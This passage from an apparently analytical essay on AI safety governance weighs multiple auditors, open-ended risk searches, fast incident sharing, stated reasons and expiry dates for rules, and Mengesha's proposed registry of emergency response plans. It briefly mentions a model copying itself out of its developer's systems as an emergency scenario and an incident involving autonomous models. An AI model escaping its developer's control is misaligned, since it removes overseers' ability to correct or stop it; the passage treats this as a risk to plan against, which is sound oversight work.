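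Little evidence supports using several auditors. OpenAI asked two organisations to review the Hugging Face incident, but nobody has shown that the second found something the first would have missed. Hospitals with different accreditors had similar death rates, which suggests that competition between inspectors need not do much harm, but doesn't show that they catch each other's mistakes. Developers that choose their own auditors can pick lenient ones, so more auditors would help only if they all had to meet a standard for competence and independence.

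Adding more auditors will not uncover dangers that nobody has asked them to look for. An open-ended search could, and a standards body could require one without saying how to do it. Developers might give testers a fixed amount of time with each new model and no list of risks, then publish what they found and what they decided not to pursue. This would take skilled people away from work on known dangers, and most of their leads would probably not reveal a new one. OpenAI once had a workstream for new risks, and Meta holds workshops to identify them, but neither shows how many dangers an open-ended search would catch. Auditors would also need to examine the findings, because developers could otherwise run the search only to meet the requirement, as some hospitals did with discharge instructions.

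### Faster sharing of incidents

A developer that hears about a competitor's incident can look for the same fault in its own systems. This worked in July 2026, when Anthropic found three incidents within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, even though their cause was different from that of OpenAI's incident. This is the best evidence for any of these designs, but it is only one case, and it depended on OpenAI's decision to publish.

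A developer that publishes a detailed account of an incident may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, and that the plaintiffs argue the models' autonomy is no defence. A detailed account may also show attackers how to exploit a fault that the developer's competitors have not yet fixed.

Two deadlines could reduce the second problem. A developer might have a few days to warn its competitors, suppliers and the government, and a few weeks to tell the public. The rule would need to cover near misses too, because a fault that did no harm at one company may do serious harm at another. But if developers reported every odd result, the important ones could be overlooked, so Carnegie's question about sorting incident reports matters.

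### Reasons and expiry dates

A copied rule can outlast the reason for it. The lawyers who kept copying the *pari passu* clause no longer agreed on what it was for. If developers had to give a reason for each clause in a framework, a competitor could check whether the reason applied to its own models before copying the clause. A useful reason would include evidence. For example, another developer could check the claim "We test after each doubling of computing power because our last four models changed little between doublings," but "because regular testing is good practice" would give it no evidence to check.

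Writing reasons takes time, and a developer can invent them afterwards. A language model can now produce a plausible justification in seconds. The open letter on corporate standards makes a related recommendation, that a standards body should be able to show how it dealt with feedback, including why it rejected some of it. There seems to be no evidence yet that stating reasons reduces copied errors.

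Expiry dates address rules that were right when written but later became outdated. If a rule becomes outdated at a random time and the next review always catches it, the rule stays wrong for half the time between reviews, on average. That is two and a half years with reviews every five years, as at ISO, and about six weeks with quarterly reviews. Desai describes a service with quarterly retesting from AICPA, an accountants' organisation, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service is a precedent for frequent checks, but it is too new to show whether they prevent harm.

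Frequent reviews take staff time, and each one gives a developer a chance to weaken a safeguard. Expiry dates are therefore safer for permissions than for protections. For example, AISI gave its test agents internet access. If that permission had expired with each new generation of models, staff would have had to judge the risk again before continuing. A rule against connecting tests to the internet should stay in force until someone makes the case for changing it.

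### Mengesha's registry of response plans

Mengesha's proposed registry would cover what organisations do if prevention fails. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's systems. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Access to the plans could be limited to the organisations involved.

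The registry could catch mistakes that don't show up in any single plan. The five oil companies, for example, all counted on the same stock of dispersant, which was a problem only if two of them needed it at once. Similarly, three developers might each plan to call the same small team of specialists, or a developer might expect a cloud company to shut down a model while the cloud company waits for the developer's instructions.

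Mengesha also suggests ways to make organisations take their plans seriously. Those with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act as promised could lose a financial bond. An independent panel with changing membership would choose the scenarios. The drawbacks include the work of preparing, the expense of false alarms and some lost bargaining power.

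No one has tested the registry. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing to a common goal when they did not know how much would prevent a disaster. Those results suggest that uncertainty makes cooperation harder, but organisations would learn about each other's plans from a registry, not where the danger lies. The rules for reporting health emergencies and classifying nuclear incidents are closer precedents, though neither includes Mengesha's system of rewards and bonds.

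The Gulf oil plans are a less encouraging precedent. Companies filed detailed response plans with a public authority, which approved all five even though some mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. A registry with a standard format and rewards for good scores could encourage developers to hire the same consultant to write their plans. Mengesha's design does include drills, which would be the most important safeguard. The authority could simulate an escape, ask every organisation to follow its plan, and check whether the emergency contacts answer the phone.
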